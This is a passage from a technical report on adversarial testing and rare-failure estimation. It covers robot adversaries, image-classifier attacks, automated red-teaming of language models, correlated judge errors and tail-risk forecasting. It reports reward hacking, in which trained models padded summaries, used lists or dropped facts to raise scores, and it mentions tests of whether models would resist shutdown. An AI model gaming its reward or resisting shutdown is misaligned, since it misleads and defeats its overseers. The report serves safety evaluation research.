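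Hopper's averages also hide a serious weakness in population training, which almost ties with domain randomisation overall but does far worse on three of the eight tests. On those three, robots trained against populations earned about 600, compared with about 1,700 for domain randomisation and 560 for robots trained with no adversary. On the other five they earned about 2,100 to 2,200, compared with about 1,600 for domain randomisation. Domain randomisation's worst result was more than twice theirs. The populations of three and five adversaries failed on the same three tests, so two more adversaries did not expose the weakness.

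On Half-Cheetah, domain randomisation did much worse than training with no adversary. The robot had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of everything else. Even its average performance across its training conditions was poor, so the optimiser had evidently missed better designs. With a different range of friction, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to 11 adversaries on Hopper. Test rewards rose as the number increased to three, then roughly declined. They kept total training constant, so each of 11 adversaries got about a quarter as much training as each of three. The robot may have learned to exploit undertrained adversaries, but they did not establish that this caused the decline. They say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. The population might approximate a mixed equilibrium, or it might just raise the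 chance that at least one adversary is strong.

### Borrowed attacks on image classifiers

An adversary can also be useful because the optimiser can't influence it. Networks trained on single-step attacks computed on themselves can learn to weaken those attacks. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this with *ensemble adversarial training*, which combines the network's own attacks with attacks computed on other networks whose weights are fixed. The network can't weaken the attacks from the other networks, so it has to learn to resist them.

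The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs that one type of network, Inception v3, misclassified. The last column gives the percentage under the most successful of 20 attacks computed on networks that played no part in training.

| Source of training attacks | Unaltered images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst borrowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
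| Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Training on attacks from two fixed networks cut the errors caused by attacks borrowed from other networks by almost seven percentage points. Adding a third fixed network cut them by only another 0.6 points and made the trained network much weaker against attacks on itself, which now made up a smaller share of its training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from using attacks that don't depend on the network being trained, and that greater variety adds little.

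They also proved that a network resisting its training adversaries has bounded error against a future adversary, provided the future one isn't much stronger on average. Attacks computed directly on the network's own weights were much stronger. When the attack took a small random step before the usual single step, the network trained only on its own attacks misclassified 64.8 per cent of images, and the ensemble-trained networks did about as badly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists the random step as a known way around the defence.

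A 2017 competition showed how much the choice between average and worst-case accuracy can matter. An ensemble-trained network came first among 70 entries in the opening round, in which attackers couldn't see its weights. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so attackers in the final round could target it directly. The eventual winner, which used a different technique, averaged 95.3 per cent accuracy over all attacks but fell to 11.8 per cent against some of them. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6 per cent, randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network.

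### Populations in language-model training

Fixed networks worked as adversaries because attacks on one image classifier often fool another. For language models, researchers more often train new attackers alongside the model. An early example, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), built a population of attackers that concentrated on different topics.

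A single attacker can be enough in theory. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender, while a separate model scored each answer from −1 to 1. They prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. A refusal scores zero, so the defender can always avoid a negative score. If any prompt led to an answer with a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's score below zero, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

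In practice, training may never reach that point, and "safely" means only that the scoring model approves. An attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, while training the two together produced attacks that were 17.8 per cent more varied in meaning, by one measure.

Later methods are designed to keep that variety. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains a model against every earlier version of its attacker, so that an old attack can't start working again unnoticed. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains several attackers that specialise in different styles and types of harm.

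OpenAI reversed the arrangement, using many defenders to keep one attacker's attacks varied. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders with different strengths, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. The final attacker used about as much computing power as one of OpenAI's large post-training runs for a production model.

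OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and the whole field of coding agents from training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over half to 89 per cent of the attacks, depending on the held-out set. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked the finished model directly and succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. That is a strong result, but GPT-Red had also supplied training attacks, so the result mostly measures R₂, the risk on a fresh list from a familiar adversary.

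Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, show how different the risk from unfamiliar adversaries can be. Their method sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 types of harm and ten styles, and rewards the attacker for using neglected cells. It also keeps a pool of attacks that once worked. If an attack has s successes and f failures on record, its estimated chance of working again is

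$$\frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}.$$

The method multiplies both counts by 0.9 each round, so older evidence counts for less and the attacker retests attacks it has not tried recently. In the last 15 steps of training, the attacker used 88 per cent of the cells, compared with 46 per cent for MAGIC, an earlier method. Between steps 150 and 300, its attacks' average success rate on four models not used in training rose from 63 to 68 per cent, while MAGIC's fell from 44 to 14 per cent.

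Attackers from the defender's own training succeeded only 1.6 to 3.4 per cent of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, five unfamiliar automated attackers succeeded 10 to 43 per cent of the time. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation, which the 120 cells don't cover, worked on 79 per cent of harmful requests when the attacker had ten tries at each, down from 95 per cent for the untrained model.

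Some of the difference may come from the judges that decide whether an attack worked. The judge used in training counted 0.9 per cent of harmful requests with no attack as successes, while an independent judge counted 12.2 per cent in a similar test. Yu and colleagues rescored their main comparison with two other judges and still found an advantage over MAGIC, but the gap between judges makes the low figures for familiar attackers look less reassuring.

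### When adversaries share a blind spot

Suppose that each of five adversaries misses 30 per cent of a design's failures. If they miss them independently, all five overlook a given failure with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that one failure in ten lies in a blind spot they all share. To keep its overall miss rate at 30 per cent, each adversary must miss 22.2 per cent of the other failures. The chance that all five miss is then

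$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222^5 \approx 0.1005,$$

or about 10 per cent, which is 41 times as high. Fifty such adversaries would still miss 10 per cent.

After the designer fixes every failure the five adversaries found, 99.5 per cent of the remaining failures lie in the blind spot. A second search by the same adversaries would find almost nothing, so the design would look finished.

Comparing the adversaries doesn't reveal the blind spot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If a design has 100 failures and two of these adversaries find 70 each, they will have about 54.4 in common on average. The ecologists' formula then gives 70 × 70/54.4, or 90 failures, which is the number outside the blind spot.

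Measuring how often pairs of adversaries miss the same failure is not enough either. The correlation between two adversaries' misses is only 0.26 in this example, and the same correlation could arise without any blind spot if failures varied smoothly in how hard they were to find. With one such pattern (a beta distribution with parameters 6/7 and 2), five adversaries would all miss 4 per cent of failures, and 50 would all miss just 0.06 per cent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a related result that the benefit of voting among language models is limited by how often every model fails at once.

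Evidence on real blind spots comes mostly from language models that judge answers, rather than from adversaries. If J judges make equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 per cent, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

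Choosing models from different developers helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. The panel of 21 was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it still did better than any single judge.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

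Training a language model against several reward models can steer it towards errors they share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then made five reward models from each, changing the seed for the final stage of training. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

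That disagreement made ensembles useful. With the largest reward models, a separate evaluator preferred summaries chosen by a single reward model to ordinary ones 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3 per cent when they were built on the same original model, and to 90 per cent when they were built on different ones. Differences that arise early in training therefore seem to help more than those added at the end.

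However, five kinds of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, persisted even in the more varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the human preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Training had moved the answers far from the data the reward models were trained on, and there they all made the same mistake.

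*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general pattern: a larger ensemble removes independent errors, but its average converges to whatever bias its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a search can exploit what remains. If a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, and errors roughly follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chosen answer's score is too high by an average of at most

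$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}},$$

apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. For 1,000 answers and nine independent judges, that is 1.2σ. With a correlation of 0.39 it is 2.5σ, and adding judges without limit lowers it only to 2.3σ.

The judges' scores alone also can't reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. Afrin and Shihab show that finding the shared error takes outside evidence or further assumptions. They recommend two different kinds of outside quality measure, such as an exact checker and a judge kept out of the ensemble, because random noise in a single measure looks just like an error that all the judges share.

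For a population of adversaries, the equivalent is a set of failures found by other means, for example by people. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers did in the same scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues note that people may still come up with kinds of attack that it would not try.

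## Sampling failures more broadly

Several adversaries can miss the same failures because they search in similar places. Drawing disturbances at random avoids this, but finding a rare failure can take far too many runs. Markov chain sampling and importance sampling, both introduced earlier, steer the sampling towards failures. So does *subset simulation*, which approaches a rare failure through a series of less severe events.

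The table compares the four methods on a failure with a probability of one in a million. The third column gives the number of runs needed to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10 per cent.

| Method | Failures it covers | Runs needed | Gives a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | All kinds, as often as they really occur | 100 million | Yes |
| Markov chain sampling | Those the chains reach | Not applicable | No |
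| Importance sampling | Those that are common under the new distribution | About 540 in an ideal case | Yes, if it misses no important failure |
| Subset simulation | Those that a rising cost leads to | About 30,000 at best | Yes, on the same condition |

The figure for random draws comes from a standard formula. As Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains, N random draws estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of

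$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of parameters in the disturbance, so a problem with 20 power lines needs as many draws as one with 1,280 wind parameters. The total computing time still depends on how long each run takes. One simulation of ten drones took Dawson and colleagues about 0.63 seconds, so 100 million runs, one after another, would take two years.

### RADIUM

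RADIUM (2024) turned Dawson and Fan's Markov chain sampler into a more general tool. Tempering, which had been optional, became a standard part of the method. In round i of N, RADIUM multiplies the part of the score that depends on cost by

$$\tau = 1 - e^{-5i/N}.$$

This factor is 0.39 a tenth of the way through and 0.92 halfway through. The chains therefore start among ordinary disturbances and can spread out before they concentrate on the worst failures. Like the earlier algorithm, RADIUM draws new failures after every repair.

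Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM in 12 simulated environments. Six were versions of the earlier search, drone and grid tasks. In the other six, neural networks with 64,000 to 266,000 weights used camera images to drive a car, fly a drone or grasp an object. On the tasks without cameras, RADIUM's designs failed less often than those from comparable methods. On the camera tasks, gradient-based adversarial search did no better than a search without gradients, possibly because objects that hide one another make the gradients unreliable. RADIUM performed better, partly because its accept-or-reject rule can discard a bad step.

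Each of these comparisons used 1,000 random test cases, which reveal little about failures much rarer than one in 1,000. A design that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000.

The hardware test was smaller still, with a one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake other cars in 20 randomly chosen conditions. The original controller failed in five trials and the repaired one failed in one. If six failures were split at random between the two sets of 20 trials, a result at least this favourable to the repair would occur about 9 per cent of the time. The failure rate also fell in the simulator, from 4.4 per cent to 0.6 per cent, which supports the hardware result.

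The same figures show an error in the simulator. With a true failure rate of 4.4 per cent, the original controller would have had only about a 1 in 700 chance of failing at least five times in 20 trials.

RADIUM produces a varied list of failures, but it doesn't estimate a failure probability or indicate how often any listed failure occurs. Its Markov chains use only relative weights, so they never calculate the total weight of all failures.

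Adding up the probabilities of the listed failures wouldn't fill that gap. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that the tiny probability of a single failure is easy to mistake for evidence of very low risk. In the 80-line grid, for example, any one pattern of four outages is about 20,000 times rarer than the loss of lines 7 and 12 together.

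### RADIUM and heavy tails

Dawson and colleagues prove that the gradient-based version of RADIUM's sampler converges quickly under certain conditions. For a disturbance with d parameters, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the target distribution grows no faster than roughly d² ln(1/ε). The conditions include that the slope of the cost changes at a rate of at most L, and that the logarithm of p(y) curves downwards with a curvature of at least m everywhere outside some central region. The proof also requires m to be greater than L.

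The second condition limits the theorem to disturbances with very light tails. A bell curve can meet it because its logarithm is a downward parabola. The logarithm of an exponential law is a straight line, and that of a power law flattens out, so neither can meet the condition.

The conditions also rule out heavy-tailed costs. If the slope of the cost J changes at a rate of at most L, J grows no faster than about Ly²/2 for a disturbance of size y. The probability density falls at least as fast as about e^(−my²/2). When m is greater than L, the average of e^J is therefore finite, which is impossible for a heavy-tailed cost. RADIUM may still work on heavy-tailed problems, but this theorem does not guarantee it. According to the paper, the smoothness condition also fails when rigid objects collide.

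RADIUM does fix a more basic problem mentioned earlier, that the weights p(y)e^J have no finite total if the cost has a heavy tail under p. It replaces e^J with

$$w(J) = \begin{cases} e^{J-c} & \text{if } J \le c, \\ \exp\left(1 - e^{-(J-c)}\right) & \text{if } J > c, \end{cases}$$

where c is the failure threshold. This factor is 1 at the threshold and never exceeds e, or about 2.7, so the weights always have a finite total.

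In the invented grid with ten conditions and a threshold of 10, the old weighting made the condition with a cost of 38 about 200 billion times as likely to be drawn as the one with a cost of 12. The new weighting draws the first 53 per cent of the time and the second 46 per cent, so the samples are much more varied.

But the sampler now barely distinguishes a marginal failure from a catastrophic one. Suppose that costs follow the Pareto law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, again with a threshold of 10. Only about 3 per cent of RADIUM's draws would have a cost above 100, which is roughly the share of such costs among random failures. A list of ten independent draws would include at least one of these about 28 per cent of the time. The repair step gives more weight to severe failures, but only those already on the list.

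### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws disturbances y₁, …, yₙ from a distribution q chosen by the tester, and estimates the failure probability as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[J(x, y_i) > c]\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average provided q gives some probability to every possible failure.

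Sampling failures more often can greatly reduce the number of runs a tester needs. Suppose a disturbance follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a design fails when the disturbance exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. If the tester moves the centre of the curve to 4.75, half the runs fail, and about 540 runs are enough to estimate the original failure probability with a relative error of 10 per cent.

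An estimate can still look precise while missing other failures. If the design also fails below −4.75, the true failure probability doubles, but the estimate stays at one in a million. The formal condition on q still holds because the shifted curve gives those failures a nonzero probability, but at about 10⁻²¹ it is too small for any realistic number of runs to find one.

Lipkis and Agogino of NASA suggest centring parts of q on several known failures and mixing in draws from the original distribution. These draws limit how much any one run can count, which makes the estimate more stable. But the draws find unknown failures no faster than ordinary random testing, so they are unlikely to find one that has a one-in-a-million probability.

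### Learning from weaker versions

A tester who doesn't yet know where a design fails has no obvious way to choose q. Uesato and colleagues' adversary learned from less reliable versions of the same controller. They trained a neural network on data from the controller's own training to predict f(y), the probability of failure from a starting condition y. The same condition may lead to failure in one run and not in the next, because chance also affects what happens after the start.

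One way to estimate risk is to draw a random start y and accept it for testing with probability √f(y), where f(y) is the predicted probability that it leads to failure. This rule is provably the most efficient if f is accurate. A start that always fails gets ten times as many tests as one that fails 1 per cent of the time, rather than 100 times as many. Each prediction takes almost no compute compared with a full simulation, so rejecting most starts adds little to the total.

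The network only has to learn which starts are more dangerous than others, and it can learn this from weak controllers if they fail in similar ways to the final one. It doesn't have to predict the right failure rate, because overestimating every f(y) by the same factor doesn't change the choice of tests or the final estimate.

On a simulated driving task, random testing took about 1,000 attempts to find a crash in the median case, and the learned adversary took five. Estimating the crash rate to within a factor of three took 750 attempts instead of 11,000. The humanoid tests described earlier showed an even larger gain in finding failures.

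Replaying old failures was much less reliable. In the driving task, fewer than 20 starts from training could occur under the test distribution, and none of them made the final controller crash. The network did better because it could generalise from old failures to new starts.

The method depends on the final controller failing in ways related to its predecessors' failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption is weakest after targeted repairs, because the designer has removed the failures that earlier versions had. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the learned method and using the random estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it wouldn't help with a new kind of failure too rare for random tests to find.

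### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). They developed it for structures such as tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. The method writes a small probability as a product of larger ones:

$$\Pr(F) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F \mid F_{m-1}),$$

where F is failure and each Fₖ is the event that the cost exceeds a threshold, with the thresholds rising towards c. A typical version works like this:

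1. Run 1,000 random disturbances and keep the 100 with the highest costs. The first threshold lies just below them, so the chance of exceeding it is about one in ten.
2. Start a short Markov chain from each of the 100, rejecting any move that takes the cost below the threshold, until there are 1,000 disturbances above it.
3. Keep the worst 100 of these, raise the threshold and repeat. Stop when at least a tenth of the disturbances are failures.

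A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps of one in ten, which take about 6,000 runs, or 5,500 if each step reuses the 100 survivors. Each step has a relative error of at least 9.5 per cent, by the same formula as for random draws, and over six steps the errors combine to at least 23 per cent. Reducing that to 10 per cent takes about 30,000 runs, roughly 3,000 times fewer than random sampling needs, though in practice it takes more because successive points in a Markov chain resemble each other.

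Zuev tried the method on a problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. With 9,100 runs, it gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same number of random draws would almost certainly have produced no failures.

Heavy-tailed costs pose no special difficulty, because the algorithm depends only on how the costs rank. It also estimates the chance of exceeding each intermediate threshold, so it describes the tail as well as the failure rate.

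The method does need a score that measures how close each run came to failure. Uesato and colleagues point out that it would not work well on their humanoid task, where the robot either falls or doesn't. A repair also changes the probabilities, so the designer has to repeat the whole calculation. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), the standard algorithm isn't practical when each simulation takes a lot of computation. The method is therefore better suited to checking a finished design than to running inside the repair loop.

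### When the cost points the wrong way

Subset simulation assumes that moderately bad conditions lead towards the important failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives simple examples in which this assumption is false.

In one example, two disturbances follow separate bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The design fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first failure is about 110 times as likely, but near normal conditions the cost function rises ten times as fast with the second disturbance as with the first. The algorithm's early steps therefore select mostly points with high values of the second. At one stage, under 0.5 per cent of the points, or about two in a sample of 500, should be on the route to the more likely failure. If the algorithm loses those two, it reports a failure probability of about 3 in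 10 million instead of 3 in 100,000.

A heavy tail can misdirect the sampling in the same way. In Breitung's example, one disturbance follows a bell curve throughout, while another follows a bell curve up to 3.5 and then a power law with a tail index of about 6.7. The bell-curve disturbance causes most of the moderately high costs, so the points move in its direction, even though the heavy-tailed disturbance accounts for nearly all of the failure probability further out.

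A third example has four separate failure regions of equal size and shape. Of 50 runs of the algorithm, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung warns that missing regions could make the estimate too low. It needn't here, since the regions are identical and any one of them gives the right probability for the next step. But a designer who relied on a single run would usually miss at least one kind of failure.

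More samples would help in all these cases, but the output doesn't show that they are needed. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes runs that reach the failure region and stop normally without exploring its most probable part, so they severely underestimate the risk. Repeating the algorithm from new random starts may reveal disagreement between runs, but not if every run makes the same mistake.

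### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually chooses its words at random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of harmless answers before it produces a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any trick to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it chose at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

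To estimate such probabilities from fewer answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. To keep the two models similar, they could blend their predictions or return to the original model after the first few words. The estimates generally matched those from random sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

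The smallest estimates are less certain. Angell and colleagues included in the comparison only requests for which at least one of 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, yet some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes matter more as real failures become rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

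*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses subset simulation, which needs only the model's answers. Its method, RARETRAP, measures the risk across many prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from bell curves and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a separate *surrogate* model. The Markov chains change these numbers, and the method measures how bad an answer is by its length or repetitiveness.

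They tested ten models with public weights and two commercial ones. The table gives some of the estimated probabilities that an answer reaches 20,000 tokens, all calculated with the same surrogate.

| Model | Estimated probability | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
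| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

These estimates concern wasted computing, not harmful advice. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly reflects its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73 per cent of the initial prompts. In four comparisons with random sampling, RARETRAP's average estimates fell within the expected range. Eshra and colleagues did not check RARETRAP's accuracy for probabilities too small for random sampling to measure.

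### Probabilities depend on the assumed inputs

Every probability from these methods holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester assumed. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would give a highly repetitive answer fell from 5.0 to 0.09 per cent when RARETRAP's surrogate was replaced with another small model from the same family, even though Qwen3.8-27B itself had not changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in actual use.

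Ordinary rewording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates can overstate the true probability (the optimiser's curse), but random sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

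Physical systems have the same problem. In the bell-curve example, the disturbance exceeded 4.75 about once in a million draws. If its standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, it exceeds 4.75 nearly eight times as often. If it follows the bell curve only up to 3.5 and Breitung's power law beyond that, it does so about 30 times as often. Only one draw in 4,300 exceeds 3.5, so 1,000 past observations would probably not distinguish the power law from the bell curve. Whether the sampling error is 10 or 23 per cent hardly matters next to an error of that size.

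Testing on realistic inputs reduces this error but again makes rare failures hard to measure. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave in conversations resembling real use, but Eshra and colleagues note that this method becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

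## Forecasting failures worse than any observed

A test on realistic inputs may contain no rare failures but many near-failures. An engineer who records only whether water came over a sea wall would count a flood that stopped ten centimetres short as a success, but recording its height would help to estimate how often higher floods will come.

Language model developers need such estimates because users send far more queries than developers test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

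### Measuring how close each query came

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure near-failures by a query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 will almost always look safe if a tester asks it only once. The tester can estimate p by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is one particular phrase, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word in the phrase.

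The aim is to forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest p among n queries in deployment, from a much smaller number of evaluation queries:

1. Convert each evaluation query's p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 is roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the second highest is roughly one in 500, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rarity,

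$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.

4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so the line can never forecast a probability above 1.

The case for a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S becomes a straight line far into the tail. Jones and colleagues expect this family because trying more queries is a little like optimising for longer, and a language model's loss tends to fall as a power law in the computing power used to train it. This analogy supports their expectation but doesn't prove it. Even if the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, ln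 S may curve over the range that matters, as it does when the scores follow a bell curve.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries and the ten highest scores happen to lie exactly on a line. The riskiest query has p = 0.001, and the tenth riskiest has p of one in a million. Going from a one-in-100 query to a one-in-1,000 query therefore halves −ln p, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score. The line continues at the same rate:

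| Rarity of the query | −ln p | ψ | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 | −1.24 | 0.03 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | −0.55 | 0.18 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.42 | Forecast |

The riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 is forecast to get a bad answer about 18 per cent of the time. But a tester who had asked each of the 1,000 evaluation queries once would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of seeing no bad answers.

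Small changes at the top of the list change the forecast a great deal. If the highest p had been 0.0001 instead of 0.001, and the tenth-highest score had stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1.7 per cent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the evaluation scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is lognormal.

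| | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

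A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The line's forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time, so they tended to be too high. Even someone who knew exactly what level one query in n exceeds, and gave that level as the forecast, would be too low 63 per cent of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it.

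The method's advantage was smaller in some other tests. Jones and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts from the line of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal fit. Forecasts matter most when no evaluation prompt has made the misaligned choice the more likely one, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the lognormal fit.

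Most of the tests on dangerous information also measured the probability of one answer, although many others could do the same harm. A smaller test sampled answers and checked them for useful information. The method forecast 75 per cent of the cases where p stayed below 0.5 throughout the evaluation but exceeded it in deployment. However, sampling enough answers to measure a small p takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the compute needed with importance sampling, and used extreme value theory to predict worst-case harm on unseen queries from the results. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, more accurate estimates of each query's p could also make such forecasts more precise.

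Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation and always drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into three main parts:

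$$\text{forecast} - \text{highest deployment score} \approx T + C - G.$$

The *rank term* T comes from chance in which queries the tester draws. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model. It usually makes the forecast too high, partly because the highest evaluation score tends to be rarer than one would estimate from its rank. If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the evaluation, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the actual one. This may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the average bias but not the noise.

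The *curvature term* C depends on the shape of the tail. A straight line means that scores follow an exponential law far into the tail. If the tail is heavier than that, the highest scores rise above the line and the forecast is too low. For example, if a cost follows the Pareto law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, one draw in 100 exceeds 21.5 and one in 1,000 exceeds 100. A line through those two points reaches 257 at one in 100,000, where the true level is 2,154. Forecasting the logarithm of the cost would solve this, because the logarithm of a Pareto cost follows an exponential law, but the designer has to choose the right scale before seeing the far tail.

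The *occupancy gap* G arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation missed. If each input has a probability ε of being of that kind, this happens with m evaluation inputs and n deployment inputs with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\,\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big].$$

Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. An evaluation of a million prompts has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, no forecaster using only common prompts can predict the failures. This report calls this gap a coverage error.

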